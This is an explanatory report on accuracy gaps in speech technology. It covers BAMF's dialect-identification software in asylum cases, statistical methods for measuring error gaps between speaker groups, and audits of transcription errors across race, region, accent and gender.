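Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong in most of the cases where it contradicts someone. Suppose 1,000 applicants take a test that judges whether they are truthful about their origin. If 950 are truthful, 50 are lying, and the test is right about 85% of each group, it will contradict about 143 truthful applicants and 43 liars. About 77% of the 186 people it contradicts will have told the truth.

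If 100 of the truthful applicants speak a dialect with a recall of only 50%, the software wrongly contradicts 50 of them, along with about 128 of the other 850. The share of contradictions that fall on truthful people rises only from 77% to 81%, so the problem is hard to see in the overall figure. But for a truthful speaker of that dialect, the chance of a false contradiction rises from 15% to 50%.

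The assumption about the liars also favours the software. "Levantine" covers Lebanon and Jordan as well as Syria, so a Lebanese applicant who claimed to be Syrian would usually pass. Splitting the label might catch more of these people, but it would probably also lead to more false contradictions of real Syrians, because the neighbouring dialects are so similar.

The 95% is only an assumption. In 2021, 22.5% of the reports did not support the applicant's claim. If the software was right 85% of the time for truthful and untruthful people alike, about 11% of applicants were lying and about 60% of the contradictions were wrong. The same 22.5% would also result if no applicants lied and the software was right 77.5% of the time. Without separate tests, neither the government nor its critics can use the number of contradictions as evidence of fraud or error.

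### Does it matter if the software only assists?

The government's main defence is that DIAS reports can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account and have no value as proof. If a report conflicts with an applicant's account, the applicant can explain the discrepancy at the hearing. If doubts remain, BAMF can commission an outside expert to analyse a separate recording of about 30 minutes, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022). A false alarm would do limited harm if it led only to a few extra questions.

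This defence depends on how well the hearing corrects the software's mistakes, and there are reasons for doubt. BAMF's instructions, *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, describe the test as support for the "verification or falsification" of a country of origin. Linguists don't routinely recheck the software's results, and the government says separate expert analysis is for exceptional cases. Beck writes in Verfassungsblog that BAMF can't say exactly how it weighs the report in the final decision, and that its staff aren't properly trained in the software's limits. An applicant without papers may also have little other evidence to set against the report.

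Manzotti objects that even a perfect classifier could not establish nationality, because nationality is a legal status and dialect at best shows where someone learned to speak or lived for a long time. She also argues that holding the test before the hearing can prejudice the interviewer before applicants have told their story in detail.

Beck adds that some truthful people don't fit any label well. People from border regions may speak a mixture of two dialects, others may speak a minority dialect, and living in several countries for years can change how someone talks. BAMF can't easily identify these people in advance and exempt them. Their speech is likely to be rare in the training data, so adding recordings of more typical speakers would do little to help them. A useful reject option would have to recognise such cases and leave the question of origin entirely to the hearing.

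BAMF originally expected evaluation results in 2018, and in 2022 it said an evaluation was still planned. The technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but BAMF had not published the results by June 2026, when Beck was writing.

The European Union Agency for Asylum has a ten-year plan for a shared language-analysis system that would include an automatic classifier. Manzotti expects authorities to use it during screening at the EU's borders, which they must finish within seven days. That would leave little time for an expert to check a contradiction before authorities sent the applicant into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards.

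## How to measure a gap between speaker groups

If BAMF published a recognition rate for every dialect, people would still have to agree on how to compare the rates and how many speakers each should be based on. Researchers have studied these questions mostly for transcription, often using a collection called Fair-Speech. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the collection, which contains about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States. The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language.

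### Four ways to state a gap

The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by one of the rates, and the ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower. The worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group. When there are more than two groups, researchers usually compare the worst with the best.

A system can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine transcription systems on Fair-Speech. The systems included wav2vec 2.0, an older model that turns sound directly into letters, and Qwen3-ASR, which feeds the audio into a large language model.

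| | wav2vec 2.0 | Qwen3-ASR (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| WER, White speakers (best group) | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| WER, Black speakers (worst group) | 41.6% | 8.5% |
| Absolute gap | 15.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Relative gap (share of the higher rate) | 37% | 67% |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR has a much smaller absolute gap and a much lower worst-group error than wav2vec 2.0. But its ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates is nearly twice as high, because its error rate is almost 90% lower for White speakers and 80% lower for Black speakers. Black speakers would still be far better off with Qwen3-ASR. Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec 2.0's result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside any relative measure.

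Relative gaps also depend on the denominator. Veliche and colleagues divide by the higher rate, which gives 67% for Qwen3-ASR. Ginjala and colleagues divide by the lower one and get 203%. Dividing by the average over all speakers, another common choice, gives about 120%.

For an accent classifier, the ratio between two groups depends on whether it compares recall or error rates. If recall is 98% for one region and 96% for another, the ratio of recalls is 1.02, but the second region's error rate is twice the first's. The absolute gap is two percentage points either way.

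### Averaging each speaker first

Suppose a region has ten speakers in a test set. One supplies 91 utterances with a WER of 0.10, and the other nine supply one utterance each with a WER of 0.40.

utterance average = (91 × 0.10 + 9 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.127

speaker average = (0.10 + 9 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.37

The first figure mostly reflects one talkative person. The second describes the region's speakers better, since nine of the ten had a WER of 0.40. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends averaging within each speaker before averaging across the group. The utterance average is still useful for estimating how much work it will take to correct this particular set of transcripts.

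Accounting for differences between individual speakers can change the measured gap between groups. One of Meta's models had nearly the same word error rate on Fair-Speech for native and non-native English speakers, 4.66% and 4.71%. When Veliche and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each speaker a separate error level, the non-native speakers' rate was 18% lower than the native speakers'. A few non-native speakers with very high error rates could explain why the two results differ.

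Speaker averages have a weakness too, because a rate based on one short command is very noisy but counts as much as a rate based on 91 commands. Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out extreme speakers, and in their analysis they dropped anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean. This keeps one broken microphone from skewing a group's score, but it can also remove the people the system serves worst. Reporting the results both with and without these speakers would be safer.

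### Resampling whole speakers

The bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary with a different set of speakers by drawing new samples from the existing data. To compare two regions with 40 speakers each, a researcher draws 40 speakers at random from the first region, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a speaker is drawn, all of their utterances are added to the sample. The researcher does the same for the second region, computes the gap, and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If it excludes zero, chance in the choice of speakers is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

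Resampling individual utterances treats 100 recordings of one person as if they came from 100 people. In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) compared this method with resampling whole blocks of correlated utterances, using simulated sets of 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30. With the strongest correlation they tried, only 41% of the confidence intervals from resampling utterances contained the true difference between two systems, compared with 96% from resampling blocks. On two real test sets, the intervals from resampling blocks were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those from resampling utterances.

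*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) shows how misleading the narrow intervals can be. It compares men and women on the two standard test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The figures below are the men's WER divided by the women's, with 95% intervals.

| Test set | Speakers | Resampling utterances | Allowing for speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
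| Clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| Other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |

Resampling utterances gave a significant advantage to men on one test set and to women on the other. Neither result was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between speakers. For this, Liu and colleagues used a regression instead of the bootstrap:

ln(expected errors) = ln(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors

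The speaker effect is a random amount that raises or lowers all of one person's error rates. In simulations with 100 speakers per group and no true gap, resampling utterances produced a statistically significant gap up to 43% of the time. The regression did so about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate for a test at the 5% significance level.

Resampling by speaker is now common in careful evaluations. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 resamples of whole speakers. But resampling can't make up for speakers who were never recorded. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) describes six test sets with between one and eight speakers each. The Shigatse dialect test set has 3,894 utterances, all from one person. Every resample would pick that person, so the confidence interval would have zero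 width, and nobody could tell the dialect's error rate from the individual's.

### How many speakers are enough?

Herron and colleagues derive the number of speakers needed to detect a gap. If each group has n speakers and the speakers' error rates within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the measured gap has a standard error of σ√(2/n). This is how much the gap typically varies from one sample of speakers to the next.

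A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall short about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (a power of 80%), the true gap δ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Herron and colleagues use a gap of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which they consider reasonable for Fair-Speech. This gives about 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about 28. They describe their test as one-sided but report 35, the two-sided figure.

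Detecting a smaller gap takes many more speakers. With the same standard deviation, a study would need about 140 speakers per group to detect a gap of 0.05 and nearly 900 per group to detect a gap of 0.02. Adding speakers only to the larger group has a limited benefit. Even with unlimited speakers from London, a study would need about 18 from Wales to detect a gap of 0.10.

Measuring a gap takes more speakers when an accent classifier gives each speaker one label, because each result is either right or wrong. Detecting the difference between recalls of 80% and 60% takes nearly 80 speakers per region. The German collection that Perez-Toro and colleagues used had 13 speakers from South Franconia.

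As in training, more recordings of the same people are a poor substitute for more people. Herron and colleagues make this point without a worked example. If each speaker contributes m utterances, which vary within a speaker with standard deviation w, σ² + w²/m replaces σ² in the formula. The table uses an assumed w of 0.30, twice the standard deviation between speakers (σ).

| Utterances per speaker | Speakers needed per group |
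|---|---|
| 1 | 177 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 100 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 35 |

Recording 100 utterances per person instead of 10 reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which people took part.

### Noise, wording, age and gender

A statistically significant gap between accent groups can have little to do with accent. If the Welsh speakers in a test set are older than the English ones, or recorded themselves in noisier rooms, the extra errors may come from age or noise, which are then called confounders. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same underlying error rate, but added a confounder that raised errors by about 11% in 70% of one group's utterances and 30% of the other's. Without adjustment for the confounder, 30% of runs showed a significant gap. Adding it to the regression reduced this to 5%.

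Researchers can also match speakers, for example by comparing only people of the same age and gender. Koenecke and colleagues balanced their Black and White speakers this way. Liu and colleagues object that matching discards recordings of speakers without a counterpart, and that a good match may not exist. Regression keeps those recordings, but in its simple form it assumes that a factor such as noise multiplies errors by the same amount in every group.

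Whether to adjust for differences in recording quality or wording depends on what the study is for. If people on low incomes own worse microphones, removing noisy recordings gives a cleaner comparison of voices but also hides some of the errors these people get when they use the system. A study should correct for wording if one region's speakers happened to get harder sentences, but not if they use regional words in everyday life, because the system's errors on those words affect them in practice.

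Researchers can't adjust for a difference they didn't record. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which one man in 20 has Parkinson's disease, compared with one woman in 100. The men would seem harder to transcribe, and without health data nobody would know why. As a partial check, they suggest comparing age groups within middle age, when voices change little. A large gap there suggests that the groups differ in some other way. Differences between datasets can be even larger, which is why *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compares speaker groups only within a single dataset.

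### Combining attributes leaves few speakers

Averages for Welsh speakers and for older speakers can both look acceptable even when a classifier does badly on older Welsh speakers. Detecting this requires measuring errors for intersections, the groups formed by combining attributes, but these groups quickly get smaller as attributes are added. Fair-Speech has 593 people, divided by four age bands, two genders, seven ethnicities, three income levels and native or non-native speaker status. That makes 336 possible combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average.

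Merging groups increases sample sizes but can hide the gap under study. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) combines six dialects of the mainland United States into one "Native" category to avoid the effects of imbalance. This is reasonable when region is a nuisance variable, but it would make it impossible to study gaps between those dialects. The paper also keeps only speakers from the most common groups, an acknowledged limitation because this excludes unusual combinations.

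Splitting speakers into many small groups makes a classifier look more unequal than it is. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% in each of ten regions, and the test set has 25 speakers per region. By chance alone, measured recall in the best and worst regions will differ by about 25 points on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects the gap and ratio between the best and worst groups, as well as measures of spread across all groups.

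For the variance across groups, they give a correction:

estimated true variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

In the example, each region's recall has a standard error of 8 points, so the expected measured variance is 64 squared points, and subtracting 64 leaves zero. Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy, and in 1,000 runs none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. When they subtracted both the original noise and the noise from resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

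Testing every pair of groups separately can also produce false positives. Fair-Speech's seven ethnicities form 21 pairs, so at the 5% level about one pair would look significant even if there were no real differences. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

### Which gaps survived in Fair-Speech?

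Some gaps in the original Fair-Speech results are surprising. Whisper's large-v2 model had a WER of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women. Its WER was also higher for native English speakers than for non-native speakers (6.1% against 3.8%), and twice as high for people aged 31 to 45 as for people aged 46 to 65. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that errors in its other datasets generally rose the more a speaker's first language differed from English, but in Fair-Speech they fell.

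Herron and colleagues suspected that the groups were unbalanced. They ran Whisper's medium model and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, removed outliers and noisy recordings, and averaged the results by speaker. They then compared only groups that differed in one attribute, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income level and first language.

| Attribute | Before matching | After matching |
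|---|---|---|
| Age | 31–45 worst | No consistent gap |
| Gender | Men much worse | No consistent gap |
| Income | Significant gap | No consistent gap |
| Ethnicity | Black speakers worst | Black speakers worse, White speakers better |
| First language | Several non-native groups better than average | Inconclusive |

A second comparison grouped speakers only by ethnicity and first language. All three models made more errors on Black native English speakers than on any other group. White native speakers had fewer errors than other native speakers, though the difference was not always significant. The apparent disadvantage of native speakers therefore came largely from the number of Black speakers among them. Ginjala and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

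The ethnicity result is the strongest, because it held across models and after matching. The other gaps may not have disappeared as completely as they appear to in the table. Herron and colleagues say they can "reasonably rule out" broad effects of gender, age and income, but each matched group had so few people that the comparison could easily miss a real gap. They note that women did much worse than men in some groups and much better in others.

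Ethnicity alone can't explain the gender gap in the original results either. Black speakers had a WER of 9.5% with Whisper large-v2, compared with about 4% for everyone else. Even if every Black speaker in Fair-Speech had been a man, and men and women of the same ethnicity had identical error rates, the gap between men and women would have been about 3.6 points. Veliche and colleagues measured a gap of 4.05 points, and some of their Black speakers were women. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a few men with very high error rates.

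The search for the worst-served combination is even less reliable. For Whisper, that combination was a group of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole did much better than Black speakers. Fair-Speech has only 22 speakers in its category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Herron and colleagues used a formula to set the minimum number of speakers, but that minimum is lower when the measured gap is large. A small group can therefore meet the minimum because an unlucky sample exaggerated its gap. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis carries a higher risk of error.

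### Reading aloud or speaking freely

When everyone reads the same sentences, vocabulary and grammar can't explain a gap. If recording quality and reading fluency are also similar, the comparison tests whether a system handles different pronunciations equally well. Unscripted speech also includes regional words, hesitations and half-pronounced syllables, so it tests how well the system works when people talk normally. Gaps can be larger on unscripted speech. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that some of the latest transcription systems still had accent gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech.

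Fair-Speech falls between the two. Veliche and colleagues gave people broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, and the speakers chose their own words. Some of any gap between groups could therefore come from the wording. Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly write that everyone read the same sentences, and conclude that any gap must come from the acoustics or the model. Herron and colleagues found little difference between most groups in the share of words missing from an English dictionary, but this check doesn't cover grammar.

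Testing every speaker on the same sentences also shows how well an accent classifier identifies accents from pronunciation alone. In free conversation, the classifier may rely on place names or local topics, so a Welsh speaker who never mentions Wales might be harder to identify.

### When the test set has the same gaps as the training set

Developers often split one corpus into training and test data, so a region with few speakers in the training data also has few in the test data. The model is then likely to do badly on that region, and the test is unlikely to reveal it.

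Suppose a region supplies 2% of the test speech and has a WER of 40%, while everyone else has a WER of 10%. The overall WER is 10.6%. A new version of the system raises the region's WER to 60% and lowers everyone else's to 9%. The overall WER falls to 10.0%, so a developer who looks only at that figure would release the new version.

Reporting the region separately helps only if the test set includes enough of its speakers. If the corpus has 20 people from the region and the developer holds out a fifth of them for testing, the test set has only four. With Herron and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.15, the region's WER would be uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. A true rate of 25% could come out as 12%, close to everyone else's.

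Metzger and colleagues reviewed 61 evaluations of prominent transcription systems on English by their developers and found that only 12 considered accent diversity at all. Meta, for instance, reported an average for its MMS model over the whole of Common Voice, in which minority English accents are a tiny share. Metzger and colleagues compare standard test sets to the regression tests that programmers run to check that an update hasn't broken anything. If a test set leaves out an accent, recognition of that accent can get much worse without the developers noticing. On one set of sentences, MMS's word error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model. The largest increases for mainstream US English were considerably smaller.

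A test set with equal numbers of speakers from each region avoids the problem. Where speakers are scarce, developers can rotate them through the test set, as He and Beigi did. The region's error rate would then cover all 20 of its speakers instead of four. That is still short of 35, but enough to detect a gap of about 15 points.

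## Measured gaps between regions, cities and social groups

The best-known audit of unequal transcription is Koenecke et al. (2020), which ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through the transcription systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems have changed since then, but researchers still copy the study's methods.

The team cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups on age, gender and snippet length. That left 2,141 snippets from each group, or 19.8 hours in total. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (27% and 15%) and Apple's the most (45% and 23%), but all five systems had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers.

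The difference looks larger if a transcript with a WER above 50% counts as useless. By that standard, the systems failed on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. The published margins of error are too narrow because they are based on the number of snippets instead of the number of speakers, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap in WER. If speakers varied as much as Herron and colleagues assumed for Fair-Speech, that gap would be more than five standard errors from zero.

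### Five places in the United States

The Black speakers came from three places in the eastern United States and the white speakers from two in California. Error rates varied a lot among the eastern sites:

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
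| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | Not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | Not measured |

Error rates tended to be higher in snippets with a higher dialect density, which is the number of features of African American English in a snippet divided by the number of words. A linguist counted these features in 50 snippets from each eastern site. One 13-word sentence from Princeville had five, including a "d" sound at the start of "that" and the phrase "done changed", so its density was 0.38.

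The systems were almost as accurate for Black speakers in Rochester as for white speakers in Sacramento. Neither a speaker's race alone nor an average for "Black Americans" would have predicted the error rate well. But the Rochester sample had only 13 people, too few to represent the city, and Koenecke and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern reflects Rochester or just those speakers.

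Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The average WER across the five systems was about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The ratio was about two in both comparisons, but the absolute gap fell from 16 points to 10. The researchers describe the gap as equally large, which is true only of the ratio.

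Since the words were identical, vocabulary and grammar can't explain the remaining gap. Pronunciation and rhythm could, but so could differences in the recordings. One project recorded the Black speakers in the East, another recorded the white speakers in California, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tapes from 2004. Koenecke and colleagues doubt that this changed their main results, and the similar error rates in rural Humboldt and urban Sacramento suggest that place matters less than dialect. However, the study can't compare Black and white speakers from the same region.

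### Black and white speakers in later audits

A later study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of region by taking all 16 of its speakers from Washington State. It tested four commercial systems on two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups. The speakers all read the same words, each in the phrase "write ___ today". The team ran the systems in 2022, so these results are also several years old.

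| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

African American speakers had a higher word error rate (WER) than white speakers with three systems and the same WER with IBM's. Scott and colleagues call the gaps consistent across systems, which overstates the result. They report that the differences are statistically significant, but with four people per group, one speaker with an error rate 20 points above the others' would produce a five-point gap.

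The study attributes much of the disparity to vowels. Some speakers pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently, unlike many people in the region, and some pronounced "pen" like "pin". In most of the systems, errors on words with these features were more common for African American speakers than for white speakers.

The vowels may cause some errors, but they are involved in too few to explain most of the gap. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on African American speakers' speech, of which six involved the "caught" vowel and four the "pen" vowel. Even with a third feature, dropped consonants at the ends of words such as "test", the features overlapped with fewer than 1% of errors for every group and system. The Yakama speakers never distinguished "cot" from "caught", yet they had about the same average word error rate as the African American speakers.

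Larger audits since 2020 have also found more errors for Black speakers. One example is the Fair-Speech results, which include recent models with much lower error rates overall. In another, *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems on conversations between home healthcare nurses and their patients. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones, according to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), an article about AI note-taking in nursing. The differences were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses listen to when judging how a patient is coping.

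### Regional accents

In some countries, audits have found smaller gaps between regional accents than the racial gap in the United States. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* covers two models, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. It reports the phoneme error rate, which is calculated like WER but on individual sounds. For native speakers from six regions of the United States, the highest and lowest regional averages were 1.1 points apart with ZIPA and 1.7 with WhisperIPA. Southern speakers had the highest error rate with both models, by a small margin.

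These speakers were reading aloud to a voice assistant, and people often soften a regional accent when they read. Each region also included people of every ethnicity, so a regional average could hide a gap like the one in Koenecke and colleagues' study.

For Dutch, the size of the regional gap depends on age. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a system on 483 hours of speech by adults from the Netherlands. They then tested it on children, teenagers and people over 65 from four Dutch regions and from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, which the training data left out. The error rates for speech read aloud were:

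| Age group | West | Transitional | North | South | Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (7–11) | No speakers | 33.2% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 52.1% |
| Teenagers (12–16) | 19.3% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 40.5% |
| Over 65 | 20.8% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% | 29.9% |

Among teenagers, error rates in the Dutch regions differed by at most six points, and the highest rate came from only four people in the Transitional region. Among older people, the error rate was 19 points higher in the South than in the North, so an audit of young people alone would have missed most of this gap. Feng, Kudina and colleagues suggest that older people have stronger regional accents. The system often misrecognised a "ch" sound that southerners pronounce differently.

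The system made far more errors on Flemish children and teenagers than on Dutch ones, as we would expect if it needed Flemish training data. But it made fewer errors on older Flemish speakers than on older speakers from the southern Netherlands, a region that was eligible for the training data. The test included only 16 of those older southern speakers, and some of the oldest people in the test didn't articulate clearly, so the effects of age and accent are hard to separate. The test recordings were also made under different conditions from the training recordings, which probably raised error rates for everyone.

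British results are less consistent. Metzger and colleagues cite Nina Markl's 2022 study of British English among the evidence that transcription is worse for stigmatised varieties. However, *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, a paper by Hung, Cardoso and colleagues for a 2023 phonetics congress, didn't find that pattern in a small test. Ten men, two for each of five varieties, gave the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions, and Google's system transcribed them.

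| Variety | First speaker's WER | Second speaker's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | 9% | 10% |
| General Northern | 11% | 18% |
| Received Pronunciation ("Queen's English") | 16% | 18% |
| Estuary English (south-east) | 22% | 12% |
| Multicultural London English | 15% | 31% |

The West Yorkshire speakers had the lowest error rates, although their variety has low status and they used many of its features. They also spoke the slowest. The London speaker with a word error rate of 31% spoke the fastest. Hung and colleagues found that speaking speed was more strongly related to errors than variety was.

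Accent strength seemed to affect error rates within the two lower-status southern varieties. The two London speakers talked at similar speeds, but the one with more features of the local accent had twice the error rate. The 16-point gap between those two men is larger than the gap between any two varieties' averages. With only two speakers per variety, the study can't rank the varieties, but it shows that accent labels leave out much of what affects transcription accuracy.

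### Non-native speakers

In the Dutch study, the word error rate on read speech was about 56% for non-native speakers, compared with 26% for native speakers from the Netherlands. Adults with a better command of Dutch did no better than beginners. Feng, Kudina and colleagues think this is because language courses at these levels teach vocabulary and grammar more than pronunciation.

In the audit of phonetic models, ZIPA's error rates were about seven points higher for non-native speakers from Latin America than for native speakers from the US regions, and about four points higher for non-native speakers from Asia. WhisperIPA's gaps were roughly eight and six points, respectively.

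Part of these gaps could come from the scoring. Software generated the "correct" sounds from the written words, using standard pronunciations. If a speaker said "dis" for "this" and the model correctly transcribed a "d", that would count as an error. A more lenient score, which accepted some similar sounds, reduced ZIPA's gap for Latin American speakers from about seven points to four. The remaining gap may be real, but some of it may come from accent features that the lenient score didn't cover.

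Results for business speech are more mixed. *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) tested commercial transcription systems on 119 hours of English-language earnings calls, made up of 125 calls by companies from 27 countries. It grouped the calls into seven accent regions. Calls from English-speaking and Germanic countries generally had the lowest error rates, while calls from Asia and from a group made up of France, Italy and Greece had the highest.

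To check for chance, the team pooled the calls from two regions, redivided them at random 100,000 times, and counted how often the gap in WER was at least as large as the real one. They did this for one system, made by their own company, Rev:

| Region compared with English-speaking countries | Calls | Share of random divisions with as large a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 28 | 0.4% |
| France, Italy and Greece | 13 | 1.2% |
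| Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries | 31 | 3.5% |
| Russia and Poland | 10 | 14.8% |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 5 | 26.4% |
| Denmark, Sweden and Germany | 12 | 92.8% |

Del Rio and colleagues count the first three gaps as significant. Only the first two would remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for six comparisons. The African result is inconclusive because five calls are too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

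The region labels are also rough. Nobody labelled the speakers' accents, so each call was assigned to the region of the company's headquarters, and an American analyst asking a question on a Japanese company's call counts as Asian. "Asian" also covers Turkey, India and Japan, whose English accents have little in common. Mislabelled speakers would usually make the measured gaps smaller than the real ones. Company names and technical terms could widen the measured gaps, but many of the words that were hardest for the systems to recognise in the Asian calls were ordinary ones, such as "part" and "there".

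The Germanic result and the Fair-Speech results, in which non-native speakers often did better than native ones, conflict with the Dutch study only if we treat non-native speakers as one group. That group includes both Danish executives who present in English every quarter and adults who have just started learning Dutch. An audit should report speakers' first languages and how they use the language being tested, because "non-native" alone predicts very little.

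### Are the gaps shrinking?

Newer systems make fewer errors overall, and Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gaps between accents also close without special effort. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with mainstream American English.

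The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One was the British and Irish set, where the gap grew again with the last few releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual model, had a gap of about nine points, the same as the average for the whole period.

Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, cases where a later system did worse than an earlier one. On one set of sentences, the average setback was 14.4 points for speakers whose first language was Nkore and 2.6 points for mainstream American speakers. Setbacks were larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and significantly larger in six.

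The technology may still be improving for minority accents despite these results. With only 16 systems, a real decline in the gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The sequence also mixes companies with different aims, and Meta built some of its models to cover over a thousand languages rather than to be the best at English. Someone with a Nkore accent can choose a better system for themselves, but they have no choice when their bank or hospital switches to a newer one, which may understand them less well than the old one did.

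### Men and women

The audits' findings on gender conflict. In Koenecke and colleagues' data, the average word error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The Black men used more features of African American English than the Black women, which could explain some of the gap between them.

Dutch women had a lower error rate than Dutch men when reading aloud (24% compared with 28%), although the training data had more men. Among non-native adults reading aloud, the error rate was about a percentage point higher for women, even though Feng, Kudina and colleagues write that women did better in every group. They also cite earlier studies of English and French in which men did better.

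The phonetic models had no consistent gender gap. Only one collection, of people speaking Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, had a significant difference. There, ZIPA did worse on women, while WhisperIPA's average was worse for men. Hutiri and Ding found that speaker verification performed worse for most groups of women. Gender probably affects errors partly through other factors that vary between collections, such as how formally people speak and how strong their accents are.

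### When the answer is a language

Accent gaps also appear in classifiers. Whisper identifies the language of a recording before transcribing it, and Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, report how often its compact version, Whisper-Small, got this right. It recognised Midwestern American speech as English 100% of the time, Welsh-accented speech 91.8% of the time and Malaysian-accented speech only 61.4% of the time. A second test compared English and Chinese:

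| Speech | Clips | Correct language |
|---|---|---|
| English, Pakistani accent | 189 | 96.3% |
| English, American accent | 204 | 95.6% |
| English, Hindi accent | 190 | 92.6% |
| English, Singaporean accent | 205 | 81.0% |
| English, Malaysian accent | 215 | 63.3% |
| Chinese, Taiwan | 181 | 97.2% |
| Chinese, mainland | 205 | 91.2% |
| Chinese, Hong Kong | 184 | 65.8% |
| Chinese, Pu-Xian | 216 | 14.8% |
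| Chinese, Min Dong | 71 | 9.9% |

Whisper-Small did as well on Pakistani-accented English as on American English, so it doesn't fail on every accent from outside the main English-speaking countries. Results for similar accents can also vary widely between models and recordings. For example, the identifier that Kim and colleagues tested mislabelled most of their Indian-accented clips.

The gaps within Chinese are much larger. Pu-Xian and Min Dong are varieties from Fujian province that Mandarin speakers generally can't understand. Their low scores are partly due to the label "Chinese", which covers several spoken varieties that differ as much as separate languages do.

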